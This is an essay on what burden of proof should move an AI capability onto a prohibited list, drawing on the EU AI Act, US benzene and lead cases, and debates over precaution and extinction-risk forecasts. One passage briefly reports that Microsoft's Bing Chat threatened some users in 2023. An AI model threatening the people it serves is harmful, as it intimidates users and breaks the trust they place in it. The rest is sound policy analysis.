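# What burden of proof should move an AI capability onto a prohibited list

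## What a prohibited list is and what a burden of proof decides

A prohibited list is a list of uses or capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) that a law bans outright. A system that falls under an entry is banned even if it has safeguards, unless the entry makes an exception for them. Most AI rules instead let a company sell a system but impose duties such as testing, record-keeping or human supervision. Because a ban is harsher, legislators, companies and campaigners disagree about how much evidence should come before it. Their disagreement is about the burden of proof, the rule that decides which side loses if the evidence is not good enough.

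The main working example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy research organisation, describes it as the first law to draw "red lines" for AI. Most earlier red lines came from soft law or company self-regulation.

### Banned practices and high-risk uses in the AI Act

Article 5 of the Act is the prohibited list. It forbids anyone to place a listed kind of system on the EU market, put it into service or use it, according to the consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Since 2 February 2025 it has covered eight practices: harmful manipulation or deception; harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social situation; social scoring; using only a profile or personality traits to predict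 that a person will commit a crime; building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images; inferring emotions in workplaces and schools; sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions; and live remote biometric identification by police in public places. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to add two more, on sexual images of real people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

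Several entries on the list have exceptions. For instance, police may use live face recognition to search for a missing person, and an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. But good engineering or paperwork normally can't make a listed practice legal. The 2026 entries are unusual because adequate safeguards can keep a general image generator outside the ban.

The European Union lists high-risk uses separately, in *Annex III*. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It includes software that filters job applications, sets credit scores, ranks emergency calls or helps officials examine asylum claims. All of these uses remain legal, but providers (the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name) have to manage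 risks over a system's whole life, test it before sale against metrics they set in advance, examine the training data for bias and document the work. The aim is to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, not to eliminate it. The Digital Omnibus that lengthened the prohibited list also postponed these duties.

The same technology can be on both lists. Emotion recognition falls under Article 5 in an office or a classroom and under Annex III nearly everywhere else. For crime prediction, Article 5 bans assessments based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, while Annex III includes police tools that assess the risk of offending on a broader basis.

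So a person who proposes a new ban often has to show more than danger, because regulation under Annex III is the obvious alternative. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of both lists, the European Commission considered requests to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. It saw no immediate need to act, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk duties fail to protect fundamental rights. This lack of evidence counted against the ban because its advocates carried the burden of proof.

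### Harm, hazard, risk, use and capability

Harm is damage that has happened, such as an injury, a power cut or a violation of someone's rights. Demonstrated harm is harm that investigators can trace to the AI use or capability in question. A hazard is something that can cause harm, even if it never does. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.

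A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk from it depends on the valve, the guards and how many people live nearby. Similarly, a model that can write working malware is a hazard even on a laboratory server, but the risk depends on who has access to it, what its safeguards stop and how well the likely targets defend themselves. A hazard is plausible when scientists can describe a credible mechanism for harm but nobody has yet observed that harm.

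A use is what someone does with a system, while a capability is what the system can do, whether or not anyone asks it to. Article 5 mainly lists uses. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus state that its new bans should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images, and the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. A company may therefore keep a model in its laboratory that could do several of the things on the list.

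A list of banned capabilities could apply earlier, during a model's development. It would also require tests of what a model can do, whereas a ban on a use can draw on records of what people have done. Elsewhere, the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It uses this definition to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", but it does not ban them.

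### Five choices inside a burden of proof

The phrase "burden of proof" usually covers several decisions. For a complete rule on adding entries to the list, a legislator has to decide five things: who must provide proof, what they must prove, how strong the proof must be, what rule applies until a decision is made, and what it takes to remove an entry. Whether a particular company has violated an existing prohibition is a separate matter for enforcement, which has its own rules of evidence.

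People first notice who bears the burden of proof. A law can require the regulator to show danger or the developer to show safety. The AI Act does some of each. The Commission must make the case for adding a use to Annex III, but a provider who believes that its system poses no significant risk, even though it is of a listed type, must document that assessment before selling it, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page.

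The object of proof is what they must prove, which could be past harm, a hazard, a capability, a violation of rights, or safety. For Article 5, the Commission requires both that a new practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and is not covered by the current list, and that other EU law leaves a gap. Neither condition requires a count of victims, but the Commission did use harm to sift its evidence. It went through 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and kept only those in which damage had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur. It also consulted governments and the public. Still, a legal test based on rights can end up relying on evidence of harm, because that is what the available data contain.

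The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The Commission refers to "substantial evidence" for changing Article 5 and "a demonstrable and comparable risk" for adding to Annex III. For changes to the conditions that exempt a system from high-risk status, the Act requires "concrete and reliable evidence". None of these phrases sets a numerical threshold, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting a very high standard can lead to systematic neglect of certain risks.

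How strong the evidence must be (the standard) and what it must prove (the object) are separate choices, though people often treat a demand for strong evidence as a demand for past harm. A law could require three independent laboratories to reproduce a capability under agreed conditions before it is listed. A regulator could meet that strict standard before anyone had been harmed. A law could also require past harm but accept weak proof of it. Article 7 of the Act comes close to this. Its factors for adding a use to Annex III include harm already caused or significant concerns about the likelihood of harm, and "documented allegations" can serve as the demonstration. Someone who calls for "strong evidence" before a ban still has to say what that evidence must prove.

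Evidence can take years to arrive, and some rule applies in the meantime even if no one chose it. Under the AI Act, a practice that is not on the list stays lawful unless another law forbids it, and the Commission monitors it. This is the current position of AI companions and mental-health chatbots. The Commission wants more evidence on them before it considers changing Annex III, and people continue to use them in the meantime. If the burden were reversed, a developer could not sell a product until the evidence was available.

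Removal tends to get the least attention. To remove a use from Annex III, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The burden of proof is therefore on the case for removal, so a use that was listed on modest evidence stays listed if later evidence is unclear. For Article 5, the Commission's review gives conditions for adding a practice but none for removing one. The Commission can amend Annex III itself, but changing Article 5 takes new legislation. Both lists are reviewed once a year under the European Commission's *Article 112*.

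### The evidence dilemma

These choices matter more because good evidence arrives slowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that makes no policy recommendations and was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They write that general-purpose AI gains capabilities quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. They call the result the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

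The dilemma is sharper for risks that depend on future capabilities, because researchers have had to study them through modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of 2025, found robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity.

The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), pointed to two kinds of scheme that might ease the problem. One kind triggers specific protective measures when new evidence of risk appears, and the other requires developers to supply evidence of safety before they release a model. They differ on two of the five choices, who must prove and what happens in the meantime. Neither produces evidence any faster by itself, but each settles in advance who bears the consequences of not having it. A burden of proof for a prohibited list also settles this, even if its drafters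 never considered the interim.

### One case under five rules

Cyberattacks are a useful test case because the facts are fairly concrete. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. They left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from general-purpose AI.

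Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in software and exploit them without human help. Independent testers have reproduced the result several times on copies of widely used programs inside a sealed network. Nobody has traced a real attack to this ability. The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitors user accounts, but has not shown that these measures would stop a determined attacker. Security teams could also use the model to find and patch flaws. A legislator must decide whether to put the capability on the prohibited list.

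| Rule | Decision on these facts | What applies in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm | No entry | The developer may release the model; ordinary computer-crime law covers attackers |
| Plausible hazard | Entry | Nobody may release a model with this capability |
| Developer proves safety | No release yet, with or without an entry | The model stays off the market until the developer makes its case |
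| Rights violation | No entry for the capability | Release is legal; a use such as breaking into private messages could get its own entry |
| Graded standard | Provisional ban with an end date | The ban lapses unless the regulator renews it on better evidence |

These are simplified versions of the rules, and small changes to the facts would change the results in some rows but not others. If investigators traced an attack on a hospital to the model, the demonstrated-harm rule would support an entry. Ten more successful laboratory tests, however careful, would not affect the result under that rule, because it requires evidence of actual harm and the tests would only strengthen the evidence of capability. A convincing demonstration that the safeguards hold would permit the model's release under the developer-proves-safety rule. It might not help under a plain hazard rule, since the model would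 still have the capability behind the safeguards. If the testers could no longer reproduce their results, a ban would lose most of its support under both the hazard rule and the graded rule.

During the first yearly review, one EU member state suggested that the Commission consider a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure, compromise databases or put fundamental rights at risk. The Commission replied that existing EU law, including a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover those risks sufficiently, and it marked the subject for further monitoring. The suggested ban was narrower than the invented case because it depended on a system's intended purpose. It would not have covered a general-purpose model whose developer never meant it to write malware, whatever tests showed the model could do.

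## The view that a ban needs demonstrated harm

Some researchers, officials and investors think a government should have to show actual harm, or at least a well-measured increase in risk, before it bans anything in AI. This position drew wide attention in 2024 during the dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. That September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that significant legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill five days later.

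SB 1047 would not have banned any capability, so the two sides were arguing over a measure milder than a ban. The argument for requiring demonstrated harm is stronger for a prohibited list, because a ban commits a government about as firmly as any policy can.

### Past harm or marginal risk

People who want evidence before a ban disagree about what it must show. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren came close to asking for proof of past harm. In an open letter against SB 1047, which Casper and colleagues quote, they objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom asked for less in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He insisted that any California law rest on "empirical evidence and science", but agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe.

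Most of the researchers ask about marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A laboratory can measure some of this risk before anyone is hurt. It could give one group of volunteers a model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets on the same task. Bommasani and colleagues proposed search engines as the comparison and wanted laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities as well as reports of misuse. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compares AI with "existing computer systems" in general. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks.

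The choice of comparison can decide the result. Take the model in the previous section that finds and exploits unknown software flaws. Free automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, as Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One such tool, a fuzzer, bombards a program with odd inputs until it breaks. The model adds less when compared with a fuzzer than with an unaided programmer. If a regulator updated the baseline every year to include the latest models, each new model might add only a little while the total danger kept growing. A marginal-risk rule therefore needs a baseline that legislators fix in advance.

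### Why bans should wait

Bans restrict people more than other rules do, including many who have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A capability ban that a parliament enacts before any harm has occurred would have the first two features. It would stop a hospital's security team, as well as criminals, from using the capability. Kapoor and Narayanan still accept that precaution is sometimes warranted.

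They also think a ban has to work better than the alternatives. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, whatever their source. For cyberattacks, that includes faster patching and paying outsiders to report flaws. For biological weapons, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. A ban on a capability works at a single point and gives no further protection once someone gets past it.

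#### Harms with no natural limit

Advocates of drastic restrictions often cite estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how anyone could justify these estimates. A forecaster can estimate a probability from the frequency of similar past events, as insurers do with car crashes, or deduce it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do some of both for asteroid strikes, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters rely on judgment.

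AI experts and specialist forecasters differ widely on the risk of human extinction from AI. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures very close to zero.

Someone who habitually overstates rare dangers can have an excellent track record, so track records can't settle who is right about them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below some floor ε, such as 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only a fraction ε of events, and by little each time. The expected gap between their average scores is then of order ε² under the logarithmic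 score and ε³ under the Brier score, two standard ways of scoring forecasts. Luck also affects the scores, and its effect on an average of N forecasts shrinks only as 1/√N, so N has to be around 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶ before the gap stands out. With ε at 0.01, that is a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score or a trillion under the Brier score.

Legislators can't use estimates of extinction risk to decide where bans should stop. If extinction counts as a nearly infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it outweighs any drawback of a ban, and the same reasoning would support banning almost anything that someone could connect to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that the smallest chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. They also object on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom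 on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast about something unprecedented when they assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Their argument is strong against a ban based on someone's estimate of extinction risk, but much weaker against a ban based on a capability that several laboratories have reproduced.

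#### Wrong targets

Rules written early may regulate whatever is easiest to define. SB 1047 covered models based on the cost and amount of computation used to train them, and Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. There was already evidence that size was a poor guide. A 2023 US executive order had defined the powerful models it covered partly as having "tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model. According to the *Recommendations* (2024) of NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, a later Meta model with 8 billion parameters beat an older one with 70 billion on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

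Casado's example is GPT-2, a language model that many people said was too dangerous to release. He wrote that by December 2024 companies had been running far more powerful models for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". A ban on GPT-2's abilities would have been a mistake, but Bengio and colleagues' later findings about attackers' use of AI weaken his broader reassurance.

These cases make a clearer case for targeting bans better than for waiting for harm. A legislator worried about exploit-writing could put it on the prohibited list, with a test for it, and ignore the size of the model.

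#### Existing law and lobbying

Many harms from AI are already illegal. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* argues that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust laws should apply to people who break them using AI, and that new laws should be added only where these fall short. The European Commission reasoned similarly when it declined to pursue a ban on malware-making AI. This reasoning works well for fraud, where police can pursue the fraudster and victims may get their money back. It is weaker for irreparable harms, because much of existing law acts against the attacker after the harm is done and may leave the developer free to release the tool.

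An evidence requirement might also limit the influence of lobbying. Casado describes AI policy as a proxy battle among well-funded organisations, and he worries about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. If every proposed ban needs evidence of harm, a regulator has grounds to reject one that is heavily lobbied for but unsupported.

Requiring evidence before a ban could weaken business lobbying more than campaigners tend to expect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. But the study measured what commenters cited, not how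 much influence they had, and it points to earlier research in which well-resourced businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. It also cites a study of congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the scientific papers cited were common to both political sides. Lobbyists on opposing sides can therefore each meet an evidence requirement by citing different research.

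### The benzene decision

American courts faced a similar question over benzene, which causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace dangers, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little data on exposures that low, so it relied on its general policy for carcinogens. Unless someone had demonstrated a safe level, OSHA assumed that none existed and set the limit as low as was feasible. Industry witnesses estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate and said that nobody could precisely quantify the benefits of the lower limit.

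The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million was at least more likely than not to pose a significant risk of material harm to health. OSHA had instead left industry to prove that a safe level existed, a burden Stevens called "concededly impossible" in a footnote.

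Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If the odds were one in a billion that a person would die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk clearly could not be significant. If they were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. Stevens left OSHA to decide where in that millionfold range a risk becomes significant. He wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, reach scientific certainty or wait for deaths. It could make cautious assumptions and risk protecting workers too much, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions.

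The case also involved OSHA's ban on skin contact with liquid benzene, except in weak mixtures. Studies disagreed about whether benzene passes through skin. An expert testified that a simple test could settle the matter, and the appeals court held that OSHA should have obtained that information before imposing the ban. The Supreme Court did not decide that point, but it rejected the ban because OSHA had made no finding of significant risk. The appeals court's rule would transfer easily to AI, where regulators would have to run a simple test before banning a capability if the test could answer the question.

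The decision's authority is limited because only three of the nine justices in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* joined the passage on the burden of proof. A fourth joined most of the rest of the opinion, and a fifth voted against the limit because he thought Congress should have made the choice it left to the agency. The four dissenters objected that scientists could not yet estimate even roughly how many lives were at stake. According to *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*, a law review note, Justice Stevens had acknowledged the danger at the hearing: "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result."

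He was also interpreting only one statute. He noted that Congress had put the burden on the regulated party in some laws about toxic substances. A legislature drafting a prohibited list for AI could do the same. The opinion supports giving the regulator the initial burden of proof by default, but not requiring it to show past harm.

### Watching open models without restricting them

In 2024 the US government considered whether to restrict open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that make a trained model work, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy, run and modify the model. NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time, and too little to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act if a threshold was crossed. One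 of its reasons for not banning releases was that a ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to judge whether the ban was justified.

This is close to the demonstrated-harm view in practice, but NTIA did not propose to wait for injuries. Published weights can't be recalled, so a restriction works best if it comes before they are published. NTIA therefore wanted officials to watch the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, to see what open models would soon be able to do. It called the delay between the two the "policymaking runway". If the runway is six months and a new restriction takes two years to pass, open models will have the capability about 18 months before the restriction passes.

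NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. Its recommendations were not binding, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind them. Choosing not to restrict took no further effort, but the monitoring meant to justify that choice needed staff, money and political support.

### Skewed evidence and delay

A regulator who has to prove harm depends on the evidence that exists, and Casper and colleagues argue that this evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court.

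Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can easily catch a model making openly hostile statements about an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. Subtler biases in the associations it makes are harder to find and tend to remain after the training. Casper and colleagues also cite a review in which many harmlessness benchmarks reflected a model's general ability more than anything else.

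The 2024 essay did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had financial ties to companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and several founders of AI firms. A note added in October 2024 disclosed that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not specify them.

When a regulator must prove harm before banning an AI capability, a company that has evidence of harm benefits from keeping it private, because a lack of evidence means no ban.

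Casper and colleagues also see a historical pattern of demands for proof delaying regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay regulation, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

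Defenders of the view can reply that misuse of a standard does not refute it. The reply is convincing for tobacco, because the harm had been demonstrated. An honest official applying a demonstrated-harm rule would have acted, and companies willing to dispute smokers' deaths would also have disputed a plausible hazard. The reply is weaker for the ozone layer, another of Casper and colleagues' cases, because scientists predicted damage before they detected it. Waiting for demonstrated harm would have delayed action even if everyone had been honest.

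The reply also does not solve the problem of secrecy. A government could address secrecy by compelling disclosure, and the two camps are closer on this than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, which would include a ban. They deny that it justifies postponing rules on documentation and reporting, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

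### How the position has changed since 2024

A follow-up to the 2024 essay, published in the journal *Science* in July 2025, moves in the same direction. All seventeen original authors wrote it with three new colleagues, and this time they listed their company ties. The article keeps marginal risk as the measure but drops the sentence about a high evidentiary standard for committal policy. Most of it is about how governments can get evidence sooner, through testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), the lead author, Rishi Bommasani, said the aim was "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation.

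California took a similar course. When Newsom issued his veto, he announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen, and other experts on a scientific analysis of advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) followed, and because the science of AI is immature, it counted as evidence any systematic analysis that pays careful attention to emerging knowledge and its context. A well-argued case about a future danger could qualify under that definition, but would not under a test of past harm.

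Casado's firm still holds his position and wants new laws to define the marginal risks they address. He acknowledged his own interest at a conference, according to Fortune (2024), saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" He added that he hoped academics and technologists would take over informing policymakers.

Kapoor and Narayanan still held the view in 2026, with some concessions. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they allow that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They don't object much to testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They remain opposed to licensing and to restrictions on open-weight models, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones and a ban would gain little time. But they admit that governments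 have so far done little to build the resilience they recommend instead. If that continues, they expect policymakers to be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions.

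## The view that a plausible hazard is enough

Requiring proof of harm works worst when scientists can predict the damage, as they did with the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone. The United States banned most spray cans that contained them in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985.

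People who hold the plausible-hazard view want governments to be free to act once there is a credible mechanism for serious harm. In law, this idea is usually called the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still decline to act because the threat is minor or the measure costs too much. Principle 15 also doesn't mention the burden of proof, so in practice a person who wants a ban still has to show that a serious threat exists, though not with full scientific certainty.

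The Wingspread Statement, written in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and campaigners, is stronger. Under it, precautionary measures should follow any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible, and even if some links between cause and effect remain unproven. The measures don't have to be cost-effective, but the statement does call for an examination of alternatives, including doing nothing. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

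Under Rio, a legislator who wanted to ban the model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws would point to the reproduced laboratory tests, argue that the damage could be serious, and explain why a ban was worth what security teams would lose. Under Wingspread, the legislator would only have to raise the threat, and the developer would then have to answer it. If the tests were ambiguous, the ban would probably fail under Rio and succeed under Wingspread. The plausible-hazard view is closer to Rio because the regulator still has to make the case. Wingspread's reversed burden is a separate position with its own defenders.

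The European Commission set limits on the precautionary principle in a communication of February 2000. Officials must start with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. They identify the hazard, work out how severe its effects are at different levels of exposure, estimate who is exposed, and combine these findings into an estimate of risk, recording what they don't know at each step. After this evaluation, politicians decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, which the Commission treated as a political question.

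Any measure officials choose must be proportionate to the level of protection they want and consistent with how they have treated similar risks. They must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The Commission wrote that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. Officials must review the measure as evidence arrives, and they can make someone responsible for producing that evidence. Because the Commission tied the review to the state of knowledge rather than to a date, a precautionary ban can last for decades if the science stays unclear. A provisional ban that expires on a fixed date constrains the regulator more.

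### What courts have accepted as evidence

Companies have challenged precautionary bans in court, and judges have had to decide how much evidence such a ban needs. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. EU ministers withdrew its authorisation in December 1998, and Pfizer, the only company that made it, sued.

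The ministers feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin, that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, and that doctors would then lose closely related drugs they needed for infections resistant to almost everything else. Scientists had good evidence of resistance in animals. The ministers' evidence for the spread between bacteria was a new Danish experiment in which resistance passed from one strain to another in the guts of live rats, along with reports from national and international bodies that recommended ending the practice. Nobody had conclusively shown that the later steps happened in people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had looked at Denmark's evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark.

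The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. It held that the institutions could act before the reality and seriousness of a risk were fully apparent, but could not base a ban on a purely hypothetical risk, which it called "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The data available at the time had to adequately support the existence of a risk. The ministers could depart from their committee's opinion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. The Danish rat study mattered because it gave some experimental support to the step in the chain that had the weakest evidence.

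An American appeals court had reached a similar position in 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps, under a law that let it control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that the agency had to prove actual harm. A three-judge panel struck down the rule, but the full court restored it by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it, so "endanger" must cover a risk of harm as well as actual harm. He added that a smaller chance of a greater harm could also count as danger.

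The EPA had a lot of evidence, but none of it was decisive. Doctors knew that lead is poisonous at high levels. But people also take in lead from food, water and paint, so no study could isolate the illness caused by petrol. The agency combined calculations of how much airborne lead the body absorbs, surveys of blood lead in people with different exposures, clinical studies, and a hypothesis that children were swallowing contaminated dust. Ethyl attacked the studies one at a time. Wright let the agency weigh them together, although he warned that it could not act on hunches or wild guesses.

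The Supreme Court's benzene decision four years later concerned a different statute, but it did not require regulators to wait for deaths either. All three cases are therefore consistent with a ban before harm occurs, provided the regulator has its own evidence.

The lead and antibiotic precedents offer less help with AI than they might seem to. Lead had already poisoned people at high doses, and antibiotics had already failed against resistant bacteria in hospitals, so regulators were extrapolating from known harms to lower exposures or a new route. A ban on exploit-writing would have a similar basis, since criminals already break into computers and testers can measure how much a model helps. With superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work), regulators have no comparable known harm to extrapolate from. They could show that a current model has some worrying ability,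 but would have to rely on theory for much of the path from that ability to catastrophe.

### Sunstein's objection and two replies

The law professor Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because most decisions carry risks whichever way they go. Slow approval of medicines keeps both dangerous and useful drugs from patients. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that bans the insecticide DDT may lose a cheap way to control malaria. If a regulator must prevent every activity that threatens harm, it must also prevent the ban, because the ban threatens harm too, and so the principle forbids every option.

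In Sunstein's account, people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They worry about dangers that are easy to picture and about losses relative to the status quo, but give little thought to the patient who dies waiting for a drug. He did not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle like Rio's, which he thought nearly everyone would accept.

His objection applies easily to AI. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, answered that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. If any of those breakthroughs would save lives, a ban also threatens harm to health, so Wingspread, taken literally, would count against the ban.

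The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to this kind of criticism in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by restricting the principle to certain cases. He borrowed his conditions from John Rawls's account of when it is rational to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable possible outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, because otherwise someone could use the principle to ban anything by inventing a story in which that thing destroys the world.

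Superintelligence seems to meet the condition about probabilities, given how widely forecasters disagree about extinction. Extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. The condition about gains is harder to meet. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". If "extremely right" includes cures for major diseases, many patients would care a great deal about the gains. A defender of the ban would have to argue that weaker AI could deliver most of those benefits or that the benefits can wait.

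In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel kept the principle general but required people to apply it consistently. A regulator first decides how much evidence of a threat is enough and how bad the harm must be, then applies the same two thresholds to the ban itself. If the ban also creates a threat that meets them, the principle with those thresholds cannot justify the ban. If several measures pass, the regulator picks one with less severe side effects. Steel called these two requirements consistency and efficiency, and together they made up his account of proportionality.

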